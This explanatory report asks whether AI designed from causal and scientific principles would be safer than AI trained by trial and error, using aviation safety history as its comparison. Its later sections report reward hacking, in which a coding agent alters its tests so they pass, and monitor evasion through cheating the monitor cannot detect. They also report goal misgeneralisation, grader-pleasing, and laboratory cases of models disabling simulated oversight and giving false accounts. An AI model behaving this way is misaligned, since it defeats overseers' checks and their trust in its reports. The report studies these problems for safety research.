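# Would AI built on causal and scientific principles be safer than AI that learns by trial and error?

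## What is being compared, and who says one kind of AI would be safer?

Most advanced AI learns by trial and error. A computer runs a large network, scores its outputs, adjusts its settings to raise the scores, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then test the result to find out what it does. Some researchers think this is the wrong way to build anything powerful. They want AI to be based on causal and scientific principles, as aircraft design is based on aerodynamics, so that people could check a system before using it and would be less likely to lose control of it. Others expect systems that learn by trial and error to become safe through testing, monitoring and repair.

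### How developers make today's leading models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. It starts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In pre-training, the network receives billions or trillions of examples. A language model's examples are mostly stretches of text, and its task is to predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network can learn to use the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in.

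Pre-training produces a model that can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers refine it in post-training. They train it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its answers or actions lead to good results. The reward may be based on which answers people prefer or on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Pre-training and post-training are both trial-and-error learning in the broad sense, because both adjust the model's settings to improve a score without an explicit theory of the task. Many of the arguments about losing control of AI begin from a feature found only in reinforcement learning, which is that the model is rewarded for the results of its own actions.

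### Four terms and a dam

Suppose an AI system operates the gate of a dam and has to keep the reservoir from overflowing.

A *causal model* describes which things influence which, so that one can work out what happens if something is changed. For example, rain and the gate setting determine the water level, which determines the reading on a gauge. Years of records would show high readings and floods occurring together, but an engineer who pushed the gauge's float down by hand would not change the water level. One can work that out from the causal model but not from the records alone.

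A *world model* is anything that predicts how the environment develops and responds to actions. For the dam, it might be one line of arithmetic: the hourly change in level equals the water flowing in minus the water flowing out, all divided by the area of the reservoir. It might also be a neural network, trained on old records, that outputs only tomorrow's level. Only the arithmetic is *explicit structure*, meaning a part of the system that people can read and check.

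*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably correct, stop or direct an AI system. A small case would be an AI-controlled gate that no longer responds to its operator's override, but the researchers in this debate mostly fear something much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on cases where AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

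### Two claims that often travel together

Claim A is that the AI itself should reason from causal and scientific models. Claim B is that its makers should design it from a scientific theory of how such systems behave. For the dam, claim A means that the controller should calculate the effect on the water before it moves the gate. Claim B means that engineers should be able to work out, before they install the controller, how it will respond to a flood bigger than any on record.

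A system can easily meet one claim without the other. A float valve contains no model of anything, but engineers can calculate exactly what it will do, so it meets claim B but not claim A. A large neural network that generates good causal explanations might meet claim A even if its makers have no idea why it produces them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise might let engineers extrapolate from the conditions they tested to ones they did not. Such a theory would help ordinary trained networks meet claim B without changing how the networks themselves reason.

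The aircraft comparison mostly supports claim B. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a version of it in a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). He imagined an aviation industry that dropped the Wright brothers' machine and bred larger and larger birds until they could carry passengers. The regulator refused to certify the birds because, in tests, they ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The breeders have no theory of how their birds work. Aircraft engineers understand aerodynamics, though the wings they build contain no such knowledge, and a bird that understood aerodynamics would be no easier to certify.

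Russell argues that developers should build AI out of elements they understand, combined in ways they understand, so that they can analyse the whole as they would a power station or an aeroplane. In written evidence to the US Senate, he complained that the internal principles of large language models are unknown (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, published by his research centre, CHAI, in 2023). According to RedShark News' *Can we ever really trust AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar point using the example of a moon rocket. He says a company that aimed by firing, watching and correcting would have reached the moon eventually, but only after losing many rockets.

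Most of the concrete proposals pursue claim A. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), he wrote that its outputs should reflect "an interpretable causal understanding of the situation at hand" and should not aim to imitate or please people. Part of his motive is that several causal models can fit the same observations, and current training can settle on one without accounting for the others, as he argued in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

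Dalrymple and colleagues place the causal reasoning outside the AI being checked. A separate verifier checks the AI, or its output, against a world model and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. They don't require the AI to be built in any particular way, and would accept one that nobody can interpret.

So neither proposal fully provides a theory of the machine itself, as aerodynamics does for aircraft. Bengio offers part of one, a mathematical argument about what the training would converge to if it succeeded completely. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that a proof about the AI's behaviour will make a theory of its internal workings unnecessary. Either approach might work, but the aircraft analogy alone gives little reason to think so. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, uses the analogy more modestly. It draws general lessons from aeroplanes and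 nuclear plants about managing risk, including the risk of rare disasters, and these lessons don't depend on either proposal.

### Safe and trustworthy

A safe system does no serious harm, while a trustworthy system is one that people have good grounds for relying on. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this difference critical in *Provably safe systems*, noting that a world with very capable AI might turn out to be safe without humanity having extremely high confidence that it is.

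A proposal can make an AI system safer without improving the evidence that it is safe, or do the reverse. Extra post-training might halve the number of harmful answers, but developers would still be relying on a finite set of tests. A better inspection tool might leave the system unchanged but give people much better grounds for using it or switching it off. A proof covers only what its model includes, so if the mathematical model of the dam leaves out landslides, the dam can still overflow under a controller with a flawless proof.

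Much of the criticism of current AI is about its trustworthiness. Bengio wrote in *AI Scientists* (2023) that builders of frontier AI cannot obtain the quantitative safety guarantees that builders of bridges, drugs and nuclear plants can, because current evaluations are only spot checks. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation beforehand.

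Tests do give some grounds for confidence, which can be roughly quantified. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The inference also no longer holds if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around cars they have learned will give way.

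In 2026, methods still could not support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says that methods which bound the likelihood of bad behaviour could one day offer assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

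### From hand-written equations to end-to-end learning

No leading AI system is built by trial and error alone. Developers write documents describing how a model should behave, and they add filters as well as software that helps the model plan and use tools. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Explicit models are rarely built from principles alone either, since engineers usually fit the constants in their equations to data.

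Real systems therefore range from equations written by hand to a single network that learns everything between input and output, with hybrids in between. For aircraft design, which has almost no margin for error, the engineer Karen Willcox recommends a family of hybrids called "scientific machine learning" because it ties learning to physics-based models and established ways of checking them.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a finer scale for the world model only, which ranks each kind by how much safety it would give if it worked. The dam examples are this report's own.

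| Level | World model behind the safety argument | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on rewards alone |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that outputs tomorrow's water level |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Software that proposes many reservoir models and has to take the hydrologists' model seriously |
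| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Hydrologists check every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | The water arithmetic, derived from conservation of mass |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The software never issues an out-of-range command, whatever the river does |

They put Bengio's approach at Level 2, or Level 4 if the model passes further checks, and associate Level 4 with Tegmark and Omohundro. They also concede that it may be impossible to write accurate models of human users or the world economy by hand. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

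### The main parties

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger comes from AI that pursues goals. They propose Scientist AI, either as a replacement for such agents or as a guardrail that blocks their riskier actions. David Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA that originally sought guarantees like the ones people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since narrowed to mathematical assurance tools and their use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Tegmark wants machine-checkable proofs, even from AI that nobody can interpret. Russell thinks building AI first and making it safe afterwards is as hopeless as trying to make an alien spaceship safe after it lands.

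Judea Pearl and other causality researchers developed much of the mathematics behind claim A, although they focus more on what a machine can infer than on control. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), a popular essay with a similar outlook, argued that systems built on correlations can recognise objects without understanding what those objects can cause.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, fits awkwardly on this side. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, rather than through fine-tuning as with language models. Yet AMI's world models learn their own abstract representations from sensor data. This approach is closer to claim A than to claim B, and a person might not be able to read much of what the models learn.

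On the other side, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods which learn from more computation overtake methods with built-in human knowledge. His argument is about capability more than safety. Engineers who trust testing and correction make the safety case for learned systems, and Stanford University (2025) published a clear account of it. In this account, developers start with realistic simulations and then move to a limited deployment, as the driverless-car company Waymo did in San Francisco. They use what they learn to improve the simulations, and expand gradually. Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which lends this side some support because a new design philosophy would not help a company that neglects the safeguards it already has.

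### What would count as evidence

A fair comparison must hold capability fixed. A pocket calculator never resists being switched off, but we can't learn from it how to build a safe system that can run a laboratory. A useful test of claim A would compare two systems that do the same job about equally well, one with causal structure and one without, in conditions that neither met in training. Fewer serious failures in the causal system would support the claim. The claim would be weaker if learned systems formed the same causal models by themselves, or if explicit models were wrong often enough to cancel the advantage.

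Claim B has to be supported by predictions. If engineers could use theory to predict where and how often a trained network will fail before anyone tests it, that would be strong evidence that a usable science exists. If developers made learned systems as safe as passenger aviation, measured by accident rates, through testing and repair alone, the need for such a theory would look much weaker.

Severe loss of control is harder to study because there are no recorded cases to count. Researchers instead look for possible precursors. In laboratory experiments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Casper and colleagues report that models can now often detect when they are being evaluated, which makes test results harder to interpret. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence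 of safety for a capable AI agent than for a bridge.

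## Did scientific understanding make aircraft safe?

People flew before anyone had a good theory of wings, and flying was still very dangerous ten years after physicists had one. The comparison between AI and aircraft wrongly assumes that engineers worked out the science of flight first and then used it to build safe machines. Science did help to make aircraft safe, but so did a long record of crashes, and the lesson for AI depends on how the two worked together.

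### The Wright brothers' measurements

Orville and Wilbur Wright designed their early gliders from published tables of air pressure, including those of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated. In *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), they recalled starting with "absolute faith in the existing scientific data" and discarding it all two years later.

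At the end of 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan that blew air past miniature metal wings. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* reports that they tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months. After a quick survey they chose a smaller set, about 30 by NASA's count, and changed one feature at a time. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that they were surprised to find Lilienthal's tables largely correct. The error may instead have come from a more basic number, the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat square foot, on which the Wrights found that recognised authorities differed by fifty per cent.

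One of the Wrights' own results looked absurd. They had found that wind pushed harder on a square plate tilted at 30 degrees to it than on one tilted at 45. To check this, they worked out how a weather vane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other would behave. If the vane turns slightly, one plate meets the wind at 39 degrees and the other at 41. Their figures implied that the plate at 39 degrees would get the stronger push and turn the vane further, so the vane would not stay pointed into the wind. They built one, and it behaved that way. They couldn't explain why air acted like this, but they had measured it well enough to predict how a new device would behave.

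The Wright brothers hoped to borrow a propeller theory from marine engineers but found only empirical formulas, even though ships had used propellers for a century. McDaniel's *1903 Wright Propellers* describes the US Navy's method as "cut and try". The brothers were not in a position to run a long series of trials, so they needed a theory more than the Navy did. They treated the propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and argued about it for months. Sometimes each persuaded the other, so they swapped positions and still disagreed.

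The resulting propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. The Wrights said they had built them "entirely from calculation", but McDaniel's account includes wind-tunnel tests of small propellers and a first full-size pair that produced too little thrust until Wilbur changed the angle of the blades.

### Theory arrives and testing continues

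General theories of lift came slightly later. The English engineer F. W. Lanchester did his work in 1902–1907, and the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl developed his wing theory in 1918–1919, according to the University of Waterloo's *Ludwig Prandtl*. Prandtl had also proposed the boundary layer in 1904. *Ludwig Prandtl's Boundary Layer* (Anderson, 2005) explains his idea that friction affects a moving fluid only very near an object's surface. Engineers could therefore ignore friction when they calculated the pressure on a wing, and deal with the thin layer next to the surface separately.

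Designers adopted these ideas gradually and kept measuring what they could not calculate. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 model propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how they arranged the propellers in families and systematically varied the twist and shape of the blades, the air speed and the rotation speed. Varying one parameter at a time gave designers the data they needed where theory could not give an answer, and aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of his field, made the work a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*.

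The catalogue was useful only if small models behaved like full-size propellers. To compare propellers of different sizes, Durand and Lesley used the ratio of forward speed to the product of rotation rate and diameter. In 1924 Lesley took charge of flight tests with five full-size propellers. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reported that efficiency in flight was close to the model results, while thrust and power were 6 to 10% higher. Designers therefore knew roughly how far they could trust the catalogue.

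This was a kind of trial and error, but it differed from how developers train AI systems. Durand and Lesley produced charts showing how each change to a blade affected its performance, and other engineers could use them to estimate how a propeller nobody had built would perform. A training run produces a working network, but very little that people can apply to the next one. Researchers who work on theories of neural networks are trying to change that.

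Even a good theory could mislead designers who used it without tests. In January 1946 Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology published calculations for triangular wings flying faster than sound. He treated air as frictionless, and found that moving the thickest part of the wing forward could greatly reduce drag. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes Vincenti's tests of two such wings in one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States. The wing that Puckett's theory predicted would have less drag had more.

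Vincenti's team suspected friction. They coated the wings with a liquid, mostly glycerin, that dries faster where the air next to the surface is turbulent, then dusted them with talcum powder to see which parts were still wet. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the ordinary wing but only a quarter of the supposedly better one, and turbulent air causes much more friction. Theory had led them to the wrong wing, but they also needed it to understand the mistake. Engineers already knew that rising pressure along a surface tends to make the air next to it turbulent, and Puckett's shape had rising pressure over a larger area.

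### From one fatal crash per million miles

In 1929, a decade after Prandtl's wing theory, commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents, roughly one for every million miles flown. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, gives these figures in a book review for LSE and adds that the same rate today would mean almost twenty fatal crashes a day. Time magazine reported a similar risk from official figures for the second half of 1929, writing that someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled planes might expect to be killed in the 106th year.

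IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, averaged over 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that US airlines had 0.0037 accidents per million miles in 2014, or about one per 270 million miles. This figure includes accidents of every kind, most of which were not fatal.

Much of the later improvement came with new equipment. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. Each rate below is an average over the last ten years for which Airbus tracks that generation.

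| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with built-in limits | 0.04 |

Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since it built most of the fourth-generation jets now flying. The older jets also flew when training and navigation were worse. That difference matters less for the last two rows, which cover the same ten years, although differences in airlines and routes may explain some of the gap.

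Most of the accidents that became rarer were not failures of aerodynamic theory. Airbus credits the third generation of aircraft with an 87% fall in crashes where a crew flew a working aeroplane into the ground, and the fourth with a 91% fall in crashes from loss of control in flight. Fourth-generation systems stop pilots from pushing an aircraft past its limits, so their designers had to know those limits. Airbus also credits crew training that began in the 1970s and 1980s and, later, better management. Aerodynamics was necessary for all this, but most of the safety gains since 1929 seem to have come from finding out how aeroplanes and their crews failed in service.

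### A billion hours without a failure

Downer (2017) goes further in *The Aviation Paradox*, arguing that regulators could not have established the safety of jetliners by the methods they officially use.

Regulators have to approve an airliner before it carries passengers, and so before anyone knows its accident rate. For a critical system, such as one that keeps the aircraft under control, they commonly require an average of at least a billion hours between failures. To demonstrate that by testing, a single unit would have to run for about 114,000 years without a failure. Testing a thousand units at once would still take about 114 years.

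Engineers fill the gap with redundancy, which means adding a spare that can take over. If each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001.

Two parts that engineers can feasibly test could form a system ten thousand times more reliable than either, if one can back up the other and they fail independently. But failures are often not independent. Birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. At Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that suffered meltdowns in 2011, safety assessors had wrongly treated the backup generators as independent.

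Even slight dependence between the parts can make the risk much higher than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both parts, the chance of losing both is about one in a million, a hundred times higher than the multiplied figure. To rule out shared causes at that level, engineers would need much the same impossibly long tests that redundancy was supposed to replace.

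Tests also differ from real use in ways that nobody can fully list. Regulators fire freshly killed birds into running engines, because thawed ones have lost moisture, and specialists still argue about which species to use, how many birds and at what speed. Two Comets, early British jets, crashed in 1953 and 1954. According to Downer, stress had cracked the airframe at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests on the ground had failed to reveal.

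Yet jetliners do roughly meet their targets, as millions of flights have shown. Downer argues that regulators appear to rely on calculation but actually rely on history. Manufacturers have refined the same basic aeroplane for almost seventy years. They waited until military aircraft had used computer-controlled flight and composite materials for decades before putting either into airliners, which helps explain how a cautious industry could still adopt new technology. Investigators study every crash, and what they learn goes into the next version, which is similar enough for the lessons to apply. A regulator who knows how often the old model failed, and that the new one is nearly the same, can predict the new one's failure rate well without relying heavily on tests.

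Downer uses Concorde as an example of what happens when designers depart from this approach. The supersonic airliner needed new wings, alloys and landing gear, and it had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far higher rate than ordinary jets. But one crash is weak evidence, because an aircraft with a true rate of one fatal crash per million flights would still have about a 5% chance of at least one in 50,000 flights.

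Downer has a stronger case with nuclear reactors. Only about 400 were operating before Fukushima, in many different designs. Even if all of them had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident, the total hours would have been too few to confirm the reliability that regulators require. By the estimates he cites, serious meltdowns have happened about once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far more often than official assessments predicted. Downer concludes that aviation's success does not transfer to reactors, because the aviation industry learned how to make one kind of machine reliable and never found a general method for making complex machines reliable.

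### Where theory comes back in

Downer discusses an objection from Vincenti and the historian Edward Constant, who think engineers can live with imperfect tests because they want things that work more than they want certainty. He accepts this for most engineering but argues that it fails when someone claims that something will almost never go wrong, because tiny errors in the tests then matter a great deal.

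A better reply is that the learning he describes depended on scientific understanding at both of its main steps. A regulator, for example, has to decide whether a new design is nearly the same as an old one. Vincenti's two wings had the same triangular outline and differed only in where they were thickest, but this changed the airflow over half the surface. A new paint scheme changes the look of the whole aircraft but hardly affects how it flies. Someone who knew no aerodynamics could not tell which of these changes was small. Manufacturers had a fair idea of which differences mattered, so they could keep their designs stable in those respects.

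Learning from crashes also requires understanding their causes. Once investigators had traced the Comet losses to the corners of the windows, every manufacturer could use rounded windows, including those whose aircraft had never crashed. If investigators had known only that Comets sometimes broke up, they could have grounded the Comet, but they could have told other manufacturers little about how to avoid the same failure. An AI developer who trains a model to stop giving a harmful answer often doesn't know much about what caused it. The model stops giving that answer, but the developer may not know whether the tendency behind it is gone too.

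This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that theory could have done the job alone.

The Comet airliner's designers understood metal and pressure well, but the flaw was found only after two disasters. The industry also doesn't learn from every crash. IATA found that countries completed only 63% of the investigation reports that international rules required for accidents between 2019 and 2023.

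### The 737 MAX

Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a further difficulty. Regulators demand less scrutiny for "light modifications" of an existing design, but they can never define the term perfectly. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much can depend on that definition.

The MAX was an update of a 1960s airliner. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which changed how the nose behaved at steep angles. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, so the new version would handle like the old one. In October 2018 and March 2019 the software acted repeatedly on false readings from a single sensor, the pilots could not regain control, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts no other MAX aircraft as destroyed or damaged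 beyond repair.

Engineers understood the physics. They knew how the position of an engine affects an aircraft's balance, and they knew that a single sensor has no backup. Boeing's weakest model was of human behaviour, since it had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond quickly. Downer calls the causes "avoidable design shortcomings" and distinguishes them from the obscure, unexpected failures that usually cause modern jets to crash. He connects them with the panel that blew out of another MAX in January 2024, apparently because of missing bolts, and suspects that Boeing's managers had come to put finance ahead of engineering. He also warns against drawing large conclusions from so few cases.

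The MAX gives mixed support to claim B, the case for designing AI from theory. Having good theory did not ensure that Boeing used it. But because people understood the aircraft, investigators could identify the fault, and Boeing could change the software to compare two sensors. An AI company with an excellent theory of its systems could take the same shortcuts under the same commercial pressure, but the theory would give outsiders a better chance of catching them.

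### What carries over to AI

AI can accumulate service experience much faster than reactors can. If 100 million people each use a model for an hour a day, it reaches a billion hours of use in ten days. But that record applies only to that model doing those tasks, and developers often replace a leading model within months and give the new one more tools and more freedom to act. A narrow product, such as collision-avoidance software for aircraft, might stay the same long enough to build up its own record. For frontier models, nobody has an equivalent of aerodynamics for judging which changes are small enough that the old record still applies.

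Aviation could also learn from its crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left everyone else free to fix the next aeroplane. An irreversible loss of control over AI would leave no such chance to correct the mistake. As crashes became rare, airlines had fewer to learn from and turned to studying near misses. AI developers can do the same, and could start with laboratory cases of models disabling simulated oversight. But near misses are easy to overlook, as in Downer's example of an air traffic controller who almost confuses two call signs and never realises it.

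None of this automatically favours the alternatives to trial-and-error learning. A new kind of AI built on explicit causal models would enter service like Concorde, with an unfamiliar design and no service record, so its makers would have to argue for its safety from tests and models. Their models might be better than those available to the makers of today's systems, but they would still face Downer's question of how anyone knows the models match the world closely enough to support a claim of near-certainty.

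Downer advises planning for reactor accidents as well as estimating their probability. In 1957, American officials studied the potential consequences of a major reactor accident, but they largely stopped such work after a 1975 study concluded that these accidents were too unlikely to matter. Downer would have them reconsider where reactors are built, how many share a site and how far evacuations should extend. The equivalent for AI would be to limit what a system can affect while its reliability is unknown, and to relax those limits slowly enough that early failures are small.

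## Why might learning from rewards lead to loss of control?

When an AI trained by reinforcement learning does something unexpected, engineers can't look up its aims as they could look up the purpose of an aircraft part, because nobody wrote them down. Developers choose a score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns it. The score only approximates what people want, and even a well-chosen score can fit more than one aim. Many researchers fear that these problems, which are a nuisance in weak systems, could cause people to lose control of stronger ones.

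### How training can favour cheating

Suppose developers train a coding agent, an AI system that edits software by itself, to repair faulty programs. They give it a point whenever the edited program passes a set of tests. The agent makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds that score above average.

Suppose an AI agent is trained to fix difficult bugs and is rewarded when the program passes its tests. An honest attempt to fix the program passes 60% of the time, but altering the tests to accept the faulty program works every time. In a simplified model of training, each approach's share of attempts in the next round is proportional to its current share multiplied by its pass rate. The odds of altering the tests then grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, every round. An agent that initially alters the tests in 1% of its attempts will do so in about 63% after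 ten rounds and more than 99% after twenty.

This calculation applies even if the agent doesn't want to cheat, but cheating has to occur at least once, because a share of zero stays at zero. A more capable agent is more likely to come across the trick, so a reward that worked well for a weak system can fail for a stronger one.

Altering the tests is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Real cases can be subtler. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discarded three days of one model's training in February 2026, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Among other problems, the model had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Flattery probably has a similar origin, since text that tells people what they want to hear often gets more approval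 than text that is true, as Bengio pointed out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026).

Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but this may not be enough. If a monitor catches a fraction *q* of the altered tests and gives them no points, altering tests still earns 1 − *q* on average. Training therefore favours it over the honest fix unless the monitor catches more than 40% of cases. Even a high catch rate may not help if the monitor always misses one kind of cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which a weak monitor could detect only some kinds of cheating. Standard training produced a lot of cheating, and when the researchers penalised the detectable kind, the models still cheated at a high rate in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

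### Removing the path through the tests

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed such incentives with a *causal influence diagram*. This is a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, that marks the agent's decision and its reward. The coding agent's diagram has two paths from one to the other:

- decision → program → test result → reward
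- decision → tests → test result → reward

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if its decision can affect that thing and that thing can affect its reward. The developers wanted the agent to raise its reward by improving the program, but it has an incentive to tamper with the tests because changing them raises the reward without improving the program.

The developers can remove that path by keeping a clean copy of the tests where the agent cannot reach it and scoring only with that copy. The agent can still edit the tests in its own folder, but no arrow now leads from them to the reward. The faulty program fails the clean tests, so tampering earns nothing, while an honest fix still earns 0.6 on average. In the simplified model of training, tampering disappears after one round.

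Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the procedure that computes the reward, as in this example, from tampering with the information that goes into it. A dam controller rewarded for low gauge readings would tamper with the information if it pushed down the gauge's float. They describe design principles for each kind of tampering that together can remove the incentive for both.

The clean copy of the tests does not prevent all cheating. The agent could write a program that stores the expected answers, and this would pass the clean copy too. That form of cheating uses the same path in the diagram as an honest fix, so the developers cannot remove it by deleting an arrow and would need better tests. The diagram could also be wrong. If a security flaw lets the agent reach the clean copy, the arrow the developers thought they had deleted is still there.

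Developers can also use theory to choose safer rewards for partial progress. If a cleaning robot earns points for every piece of dirt it picks up, it can earn more by dropping the dirt and collecting it again. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recalls a result that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. Give every situation *s* a progress score φ(*s*), and add the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

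γφ(*s′*) − φ(*s*)

Here γ is the factor by which the robot's training discounts later rewards. With this bonus, the robot loses about as much by dropping dirt as it gained by picking it up, so repeating the cycle earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best, whatever progress score the designers choose.

In both examples, the designers use causal or mathematical science to plan the training, but they don't build it into the AI, which could be an ordinary network that nobody can interpret. The examples therefore support claim B, the case for designing AI from a theory of how it will behave, but not claim A, that the AI itself should reason from causes. The theory is also narrower than aerodynamics, since it predicts which behaviour the rewards favour but not what a particular network will learn.

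### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong aim even when the reward is exactly right. *Goal misgeneralisation* means a system behaves well in training but competently pursues a different aim in new conditions. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first released in 2021, formally published in 2022), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

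The agent earned points only for collecting the coin, so it had not hacked its reward. On every training level, heading for the coin earned the same points as heading for the right-hand end, so no amount of extra scoring on those levels could have distinguished the two aims.

A success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. When the coin was placed at random, the agent did not seek it out but still collected it in 59.13% of levels, often only because it was in the way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference could have come from the trained agent being better at dodging.

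Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found a simple fix. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. A general-purpose model does thousands of kinds of work, and its developers don't have a list of the things that happened to occur together in its training.

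For such models, one possible wrong aim is to please whoever or whatever awards the score. In most training tasks, pleasing the grader and doing what the user wants lead to the same action, much as aiming for the coin and aiming for the end of the level did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late stage of a model's training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

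They measured this tendency by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The measure is how much the two copies' coding styles differ, which will be a lot if both follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this method to successive stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI model, before any safety training. The difference grew as reinforcement learning went on, but stayed near zero when the documents compared authorities other than the grader. The late version's honesty, such as whether it kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool, also depended much more on what it had learned about graders.

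### Does cheating in training spread?

In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaves elsewhere. They gave models information about possible cheats, either in the prompt or in documents used for earlier training, and then trained the models with rewards on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding. Training on the documents alone had not caused this misbehavior, which suggested that the cheating was responsible.

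In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with four openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes and, for comparison, trained models the same way with the loopholes closed. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them, even though the prompt also told them not to.

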